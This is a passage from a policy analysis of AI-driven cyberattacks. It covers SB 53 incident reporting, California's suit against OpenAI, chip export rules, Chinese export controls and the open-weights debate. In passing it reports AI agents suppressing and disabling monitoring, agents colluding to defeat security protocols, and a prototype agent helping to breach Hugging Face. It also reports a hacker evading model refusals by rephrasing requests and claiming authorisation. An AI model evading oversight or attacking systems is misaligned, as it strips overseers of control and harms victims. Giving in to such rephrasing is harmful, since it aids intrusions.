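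If those figures are right, the public knew of at most a third of the incidents that OpenAI knew of. This is a rare estimate of how much a developer leaves out of the public record, and it comes from one of the companies that publish most, but it is one side's account in a lawsuit. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and OpenAI may still have been investigating others. Nobody has published a similar figure for other developers, so these figures can't show whether OpenAI is unusually secretive.

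California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, describes the allegation as one of stonewalling. Even with subpoenas, the state says it has obtained a count of the incidents but not their full details.

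OpenAI disputes this account. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would continue to share information with the attorney general.

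The complaint also cites an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is closer to the conduct covered by SB 53's deception rule than a simple break-in is. Whether OpenAI had to report it under the law depends on whether the agents used deception and whether their behaviour showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI did file a report, the law keeps it confidential.

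The title page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The state may have chosen them because they don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. They also offer remedies beyond fines, and the state wants a court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations.

The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

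Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls California's case against OpenAI the first state lawsuit over the AI cyberattacks. The case tests whether the state can punish a developer for unsafe testing and misleading assurances. It won't establish how well SB 53's reporting system works. The first summaries in 2027 will be more useful for that, especially if they include the number of reports the office received and the number it judged to qualify.

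### California's plan to close the gap

In September 2026, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. Newsom asked how California could require outside evaluators, verify companies' safety frameworks and ensure that someone can shut down a dangerous model. According to Jefferson Public Radio, he also asked for a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

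*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations released on November 18. They include state safety standards for all AI companies, broader incident reporting, state authority to order an emergency shutdown, and independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

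CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, because under the present definition developers do not have to report most break-ins.

The plan also tries to make outside evaluators more independent. California would license them and could withdraw the licence of any that lacked independence or expertise. The state would also consider having officials assign evaluators to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about losing work.

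Newsom had already signed two laws on outside evaluation that September. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, but neither law requires companies to use these organisations or auditors.

The recommendations don't change the law by themselves. Legislators can't introduce new bills until they return to Sacramento on December 7. As of November 26, Newsom was considering a special session but was still waiting for legislative leaders to agree, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

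### Federal testing on unpublished terms

The federal government has relied on private arrangements with developers. Semafor reports that the White House has asked frontier developers to submit their most powerful models for a cybersecurity assessment 30 days before release. The White House discussed the terms with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to publish the details.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. It has the same reasons as developers to withhold working exploits and test questions. A column in Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start on new offensive and defensive abilities, which it would want to keep private. It also argues that there is little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe and regulators will have to learn from experience, as they did with early aircraft.

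Safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and the column concedes part of their case. Nobody keeps the methods for approving new medicines or the safety tests for cars secret, and a hidden process gives the public little reason to trust the result. If a model goes on sale after a federal test, outsiders can't tell whether it passed, whether the government objected, or whether failing would have had any consequences.

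The critics have the stronger argument about the rules and the verdicts. The government could publish which models it tested, when and for how long, and what result would have led it to object, without revealing any exploits. AISI already publishes many of its results. Secrecy also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that wants to use a model's offensive skills has a reason to say little about them.

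The arrangement would miss several kinds of model even if it worked well. A 30-day test before release would not apply to models that never go on sale, such as the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. Politico, cited by Semafor, reports that the vetting would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. Many attackers prefer cheap models, and the ones they use most often in ARTEX installations are Chinese.

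The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Donald Trump on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose an auditor before they know exactly what it will check.

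Congress could replace these arrangements with federal law. In mid-November its members were still debating AI regulation, and some proposed requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters. A federal law could improve on the state laws or weaken them, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California may also let developers report incidents under equivalent federal rules, even if those rules don't require a report to the state, whereas New York would still receive a copy of the report.

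The British government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI has remained voluntary.

### Employees as a check on missing reports

If a developer leaves an incident out of its reports, its own staff are the most likely to know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

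Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers must see the complaints at least once a quarter, except for any complaint that accuses them personally.

The act makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. From 2027, the attorney general must give the Legislature and governor a yearly summary, without names, of employees' reports.

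These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice an agent attacking another company may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect the engineer. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the final act doesn't mention them. The November recommendations would extend protection to contractors and former employees.

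Whether an employee is protected also depends on what they report. A safety employee might know that the company hid a break-in that hurt nobody. If the break-in wasn't a critical safety incident, hiding it may not violate the act or pose a specific danger of catastrophe. The narrow definition of an incident therefore weakens the protection for people who would report hidden incidents.

SB 53's protection also doesn't cover talking to journalists, so the act would not specifically protect an employee who told a reporter about a dispute like the one inside OpenAI over the German wiki.

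Illinois has similar whistleblower protections, though its act lacks California's rule on who must prove the reason for a dismissal. New York's final act has no such protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so employees there have to rely on other laws. The EU's general whistleblower rules protect a wider group, including contractors and former workers.

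Whistleblowers can only report what they know. Legal protection wouldn't have helped OpenAI's on-call staff recognise how serious the June alert was, and it doesn't expose incidents that nobody has found.

### Who falls outside these laws

The computing thresholds exclude many developers. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is six times the parameters it uses per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 7% of the state threshold and below the level at which the EU presumes that its strictest duties apply.

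Computing power is an imperfect guide to hacking skill. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by training the same base model further, and Booz Allen made a low-ranked model much more effective by giving it better software. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It could suggest a test based on what a model can do, but a developer would then have to test the model before knowing whether the law applied.

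The laws usually don't cover people who modify someone else's model either. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards uses a tiny fraction of that. Chinese developers must follow China's rules, and those whose models exceed the thresholds may also be subject to the American or EU laws. But a state attorney general would find it hard to investigate a company with no staff or assets in the United States.

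Outside testers, such as the firm whose test of Kimi K3 went wrong, don't have to report either, because the state laws place the duty on developers. Testers may still report through the channel for members of the public.

The laws leave governments the most freedom. The state laws exclude lawful activity of the US federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A foreign intelligence agency or a criminal who retrained an open-weight model on their own servers and used it to steal files would not have to file a report under any of the four laws.

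## Tools for actors who do not disclose

A disclosure law works only on an organisation that a government can identify, question and fine. Governments have other ways to learn about cyber-capable models and how people use them, but none covers every actor who does not disclose.

### Four kinds of non-disclosing actor

A quiet company publishes little but is still subject to the law. Google, for example, did not confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies until a newspaper reported it. A court or regulator can make such a company hand over documents if someone knows what to ask for.

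A foreign developer may publish a model's weights and say nothing about its hacking skills, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. The American state laws don't help here because Chinese models appear to fall below their threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, cites estimates that no Chinese model released by October 20, 2026 had reached that threshold and that the largest had used about a fifth of that amount.

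A company or state that keeps a model secret offers nothing to download or buy, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

A private attacker runs a model on owned or rented hardware. The attacker hides the attack, but the model is often well known.

| Tool | Quiet company | Foreign developer of open weights | Holder of a secret model | Private attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing without consent | Partly, through paid access | Yes | No | Reveals what the attacker's model can do, not what the attacker does |
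| Reports on large-scale computing | Yes | If it uses chips or clouds whose suppliers must report | On the same condition | No, because an attack needs too few chips |
| Identity checks by clouds and model hosts | Seldom needed | Partly, when it rents abroad | Partly, when it rents abroad | On rented hardware, unless the identity is false or stolen |
| Conditions on sales and contracts | Yes | Only where it sells something | No | No |
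| Reports by victims | If its model attacks someone | If investigators recognise the model | If someone notices an attack | Yes, if the victim notices |
| Exchange of threat signals | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Yes, if the attacker reuses servers or tools |
| Intelligence collection | Within legal limits | Yes, but seldom needed | Yes | For the most important targets |
| Verification between states | If its government agrees | If its government agrees | If its government agrees and declares the site | No |

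### Testing without the developer's consent

The licence for a published model usually lets anyone run it, so a tester needs hardware but no further permission. Such testing has the best record of the eight tools, and it has produced most of what outsiders know about the hacking skills of Chinese models.

Outside testing works much less well on closed models. Testers can buy access like other customers, but the developer can close their accounts or change the model between tests. The developer's safeguards may also block the model from completing tasks it is capable of, which would lower its score.

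No federal law gives American officials the right to test a model before release. President Trump's June 2026 executive order asks developers to submit models voluntarily and directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a stronger bill, would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend the release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Congress has not passed the bill, and the Secretary could use that power only against a model that officials knew about.

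A developer can defeat this tool by keeping its weights private. The journalists Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Outsiders can still pay to use such a model, but they can't retrain it or switch off its safeguards to find out what a thief or a government could do with it.

### Following the chips and checking the customers

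Training a large model takes thousands of chips for months, so a government could learn of an unannounced training run by requiring chip sellers and cloud companies to report unusually large purchases or rentals. President Biden's 2023 executive order put reporting duties on the developers of advanced models, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

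The closest current American measure is an export rule. After the United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, Chinese companies began renting the same chips in data centres elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers. On November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued an interim rule to stop this workaround.

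Under the rule, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in Macau or any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre refuses to share this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). US-based companies can ship chips to their own sites in five high-risk countries without a licence, but must report every month.

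The limit is low enough to catch the training of a large model. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that rate, 750 H100s would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need about two years to reach the 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train the largest known Chinese models.

An attacker could run GLM-5.3 on 16 H100s, about 2% of the limit. The model has about 700 billion parameters, which take up 700 gigabytes at one byte each, and two servers with eight H100s each have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Lowering the limit enough to catch an attacker with 16 chips would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

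The rule also shows officials who is renting chips, but not what they are training. It could miss a developer that uses further training to make an existing model better at hacking, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, because this can take much less computing power than training a new model. And it doesn't apply to chips that China designs and makes without American technology.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought its existing authority was insufficient. The rule was due to take effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced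 Computing* (2026).

Intermediaries are another weakness. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on November 23, 2026. Nvidia has since said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where their chips are. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which would give officials a second figure to compare with suppliers' records.

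Customer checks could also help against private attackers, but the American rule is designed to identify companies tied to restricted countries, not criminals. A cloud company that verified every customer could tell police who had rented a server used in an attack. That fails if the attacker uses a stolen account. In the 2025 intrusion in which the attacker ran Claude through the victim's own cloud account, even a perfect identity check would have led to the victim.

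Websites that host model weights could verify identities too, but the check would have to work every time, because one person with a genuine passport can download the file and post it elsewhere for others to download without passing the check.

### Conditions on sales and government contracts

A government can refuse to let a company sell a model, or refuse to buy it, until the company provides information. The EU's AI Act works this way for general-purpose models on the European market. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft clause for US federal contracts that includes requirements on the use of "American AI systems". A preference for American models would keep Chinese ones out of government offices but wouldn't produce new information about either.

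A transparency condition would require every supplier to provide an independent cyber test, a description of the state of the safeguards during the test, and a declaration that it has searched its records for break-ins. American companies with large government contracts would have a strong reason to comply. Some Chinese companies might too, since Z.ai offers its models through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The government could impose the condition on Amazon, which it can regulate much more easily than a company in Beijing.

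Requiring disclosure before American clouds can offer a model would work poorly for open-weight models, because developers give them away. A Chinese developer removed from those clouds would lose some income, but attackers could still download its models elsewhere, so the condition would mostly affect law-abiding customers. It would also put no pressure on a state that builds a model for its own spies, since that state has no sales to lose.

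### Reports from victims and shared signals

Victims can reveal an attack even if nobody knows which model the attacker used. But most victims never report attacks, and countries that require reports don't necessarily learn from them whether AI was involved, as with the 830 cases Japan counted in half of October.

Governments could fix part of this cheaply. They could add questions to reporting forms about whether investigators looked for signs of AI and what they found, then pay for full investigations of a random sample of cases. If Japan had investigated 100 of its 830 cases this way, it could have estimated the share that involved AI to within about nine percentage points, apart from cases in which the attackers hid the AI well. The public would learn more from this than from another year of unexamined totals, though the sample would still exclude attacks that nobody reported.

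Lawsuits by victims could also reveal information about companies that do not disclose. Crowell & Moring list two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. Victims who sue could demand internal records, as California did when it investigated OpenAI. Neither bill is law, and victims must first find out whose agent was involved.

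*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, run in the public interest, to combine signals from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies whose systems AI agents use. It would be modeled on the Global Signal Exchange, an existing body for sharing threat signals.

Suppose an attacker rents a server, installs a DeepSeek model and starts probing hospitals. No model provider has logs, because the model runs on the rented server. But a decoy server records the attacker's IP address, and a hospital's security firm records the same address a day later. The cloud company knows that the customer opened the account last week and has kept 16 chips busy day and night since. Each fact is weak evidence, but together they could justify suspending the account before the attacker reaches another hospital.

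If the exchange received lists of attacks from both providers and investigators, it could also match the cases and publish a better estimate of the total without naming the victims. This is the best argument for making the exchange public, since private channels between companies already exist.

It would have problems of its own. Companies would have to trust it with evidence about their customers, an attacker who got access to it could learn which servers investigators had spotted, and a mistaken match could cut off an innocent customer. An attacker who owned the hardware and changed addresses often would leave little to match.

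The closest thing the United States has to a system for tracking who uses AI to attack is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates work on security problems that AI discovers. The White House announced it on July 14, 2026, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Gold Eagle may help software makers fix flaws faster, but that is different from tracking attackers.

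### What gives a secret model away

In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* used an imaginary Z.ai model to set out three scenarios for what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. In the first, the company publishes the weights and the authorities react afterwards. In the second, ministries and trusted companies get the model first, and the public gets a restricted version months later. In the third, the state keeps the strong version, the company publishes a weakened one, and outsiders hear only rumours.

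| Writer | Open release | Staged access | Secret model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene | 30% | 25% | 45% |

The average estimate for a secret model is about 23%, but it means little because the estimates are not independent. They are the opinions of four well-informed colleagues who had debated the question with one another. The range of 10% to 45% is more informative.

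Irene bases the high figure on China's history of secret strategic projects, including its early nuclear weapons programme and the hidden industrial cities of the 1960s, and thinks a model is easier to hide than a factory. Lily doubts that the state would take over, because private companies have done so well without it. Jordan thinks officials learned from their crackdown on technology companies that the state can't reliably produce such breakthroughs itself, but Jordan also doubts that a security service would let everyone have a powerful hacking tool.

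The first real case looked like a mix of the open and staged scenarios. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to security partners for two weeks in August and then published the weights. That doesn't refute Irene's forecast, since a ministry could hold a stronger model while companies publish others, though Irene concedes that we may never find out whether one does.

Three kinds of evidence could narrow the uncertainty a little. The first is an estimate of computing power. If analysts knew how many chips a country had, they could rule out training runs too large for those chips. But ChinaTalk reports that nobody has a high-confidence estimate for China, despite considerable effort. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 5,800 H100s about 100 days at the 40% efficiency used earlier. A large technology company could fit a run of that size into its normal work.

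Satellite images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, which can reveal a new data centre and roughly how much electricity it could use. They don't show which chips are inside, how busy they are, or whether they are being used to train a hacking model or to run a video recommendation system. The run in the example would need about eight megawatts, which wouldn't stand out at a large site.

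Staff are harder to hide, because China has few leading AI researchers, most of them know one another, and many have worked abroad. If several stopped publishing, missed conferences and gave up their passports, colleagues would notice. This could reveal that a secret project existed, but not how good its model was. Researchers also stop publishing when they join a company that guards its trade secrets. A state could reduce these signs by leaving the researchers in their current jobs. In ChinaTalk's scenario of a secret project, for example, Z.ai keeps releasing ordinary products while a separate team works for the government.

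Outsiders have no way to tell whether a developer has shelved its stronger model out of caution or given it to a ministry. Moonshot was being careful when it released only a filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and there is no public evidence that it gave the stronger version to the state.

When developers do not disclose their models, intelligence agencies can still intercept messages, recruit insiders and break into laboratories. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said it was "quite possible" that China privately had very good models. He offered no evidence, and another executive in the article replied that China lacked the chips and data. An agency with a source inside a Chinese laboratory could find out for itself whether such models exist.

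Intelligence would seldom settle for the public what tools these actors have, because agencies protect their sources and may prefer to study a rival's tools quietly rather than warn the targets. When officials do speak, they choose what to release, much as companies do. The British warning that Russian hackers were retraining open models is useful, but nobody outside government can check it.

A lapse in legal authority can also interrupt collection. Section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, lapsed on June 12, 2026 because Congress could not agree on renewing it. But Lau and colleagues expected collection to continue under existing certifications until March 2027.

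### Checks between governments

If two governments feared each other's secret models, they could agree to inspections. They might declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips and compare power use with the declared work. They might also keep records that inspectors could use to confirm what a training run had produced.

Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and breaks the agreement at ten of them. Inspectors who visited 20 at random would have about a 66% chance of reaching at least one of the ten, and would then have to recognise the violation. If the country broke the agreement at an undeclared site, inspectors would have no chance of reaching it by visiting declared sites. They would first need satellite images or intelligence to find it.

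Such an agreement could cover very large training runs but not the use of models for hacking. It is harder to verify that a government has given up a model than that it has given up uranium, which inspectors can weigh and take away. The weights of a 700-billion-parameter model fit on a portable drive, so a government could delete them in front of an inspector and keep a hidden copy. The inspections would also expose trade secrets and military work, which gives both sides a reason to refuse them.

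No such system exists. In October 2026 the United States and China were making progress on something much more modest, a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. The mechanism could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. But each government would decide which incidents to mention, so the mechanism would give no assurance about the ones left out.

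### What China's own rules would reveal, and to whom

China already registers AI models, but ChinaTalk describes a system built around services that could "shape public opinion". The government doesn't seem to monitor releases for cyber or biological capabilities. A model that isn't available to the public might therefore never be registered, even if it had strong hacking capabilities. Developers also talk to regulators informally, so officials probably know more than the registry contains.

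On October 16, 2026, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls, including six whose export would be banned outright. The controls would cover the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten by measures such as performance or usage. The Commerce Ministry's explanation, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) show that the effect of the controls depends heavily on how a model leaves the country.

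| What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or code already public | Exempt |
| New release of a covered model's weights | Licence, granted automatically |
| Use of a covered model through an online service | Not an export |
| Covered model installed on foreign servers | Licence, possibly automatic on the company's own cloud |
| AI tools for finding software flaws, above set benchmarks | Licence |
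| AI that writes and disguises malicious code, above set thresholds and able to attack critical systems | Banned |

The consultation ended on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on December 3. One part has been in force since October 16 and requires exporters to register with the ministry before they transfer any of the listed technologies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example.

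The main evidence that these rules would slow proliferation is how companies have reacted. Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship model. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the proposed ban. A company that isn't sure whether its general-purpose model counts as a malicious-code tool has a good reason to make it worse at writing malicious code. Officials could also use what they learn from registration to tighten the automatic licences later.

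But other motives could explain the same decisions. Tencent's chief AI scientist spoke of models becoming capable of real harm, and Chinese developers had begun to close their models to earn money before the proposal appeared. Under the draft, open releases would go ahead almost as soon as the company files. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a state media report that two leading developers had registered and published their models within a week. State media have an interest in showing that the system runs smoothly, but they seem unlikely to have invented this.

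The thresholds also fit the danger poorly. Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had more than two trillion parameters. None came from DeepSeek, which attackers favour, or from Z.ai, which made the strongest open hacking model CAISI had tested by September. The rule would cover those two developers only through its vaguer top-ten test. Copies already in circulation would stay exempt, possibly including the attack tool ARTEX. ChinaTalk adds that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rule becomes final.

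Outsiders could see less of cyber-capable AI even if it spreads almost as widely. If more developers follow Alibaba and sell access without releasing weights, foreign testers will be unable to run those models on their own servers. They could still test them as customers, because the draft does not treat access through an online service as an export. Alibaba would hold the logs of any attackers who used its service, but it has no known series of public threat reports. The Chinese state could obtain those logs much more easily than a foreign victim could.

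Registration, too, informs only Beijing, by giving it a list of who is sending what abroad. Charles Li of TeamT5, an organisation that tracks hacking groups in Asia, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capability as a strategic asset. If so, the controls may keep foreigners from getting the best hacking models without limiting what the state does with them.

China's planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. These standards could help outsiders if they require developers to publish the results of cyber tests, but results that go only to regulators will inform Beijing and not outsiders.

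The draft as written would probably do little to stop weights from spreading, because it licenses open releases automatically. Weakening models looks more effective, although retraining could undo some of it. The rules are more likely to reduce visibility, and they would reduce it most if officials began to refuse licences, which is also when they would do most to slow proliferation.

### Whether to restrict open weights

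The main argument for restricting open weights is that a developer can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but cannot withdraw weights it has published. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026) makes this argument and sets out American options for dealing with Chinese models. It focuses mainly on biological weapons but applies the same options to hacking. Most of them would be used only if the government concluded that the risk was unacceptable, for instance after standard tests.

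Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, so that developers could publish low-risk models freely but would have to justify publishing riskier ones. The main obstacle they identify is that one company can publish what another considers too dangerous. A strict rule in one country would then mostly lead people to download models from other countries.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would put the effort into defence. Uren's main example is a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models together flagged only ten requests. Each time, the hacker rephrased the request and stressed that the work was authorised. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same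 with a model running on a local machine.

The example also weakens the claim that closed models keep attackers visible. OpenAI and Anthropic held the records, but the public learned of the case because researchers received a copy of the hacker's files from a hijacked server. The companies could still search their records, which nobody could have done if the hacker had used downloaded weights.

Closing models would also take away the privacy and freedom to experiment that open weights give defenders and researchers. Uren notes that security researchers have become better at finding flaws by using open models, even though these are weaker than the best closed ones. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, writes that open models bring China attention, goodwill and users whom its companies lack the chips to serve themselves. Webster thinks cyber threats to China's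 own interests could eventually outweigh these benefits, but evidently had not done so by August.

Much of the disagreement is about what defenders would do with a delay. Suppose a model with a new level of hacking skill can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. About 890 would be left after two weeks, the time Z.ai took with GLM-5.3, and about 260 after six months. If defenders don't have access, or don't use it, all 1,000 remain and the delay achieves nothing. A restriction is therefore most useful for the first model at a new level, if defenders spend the period of restricted access on repairs, and is of very little use once a comparable model is free to download.

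Restricting the release of model weights also makes independent testing harder, which supporters of restriction tend to overlook. Z.ai did not disclose how well GLM-5.2 can hack, and the public knows only because CAISI and AISI could download the model and test it. Governments that press developers to close their models could preserve much of this testing by requiring developers to give independent testers a copy without the outer safeguards and let them publish the scores. Western governments can't impose that on Z.ai or Alibaba. They could make it a condition of hosting the models on American or European clouds, but if a developer refused, its model would be both closed and untested.
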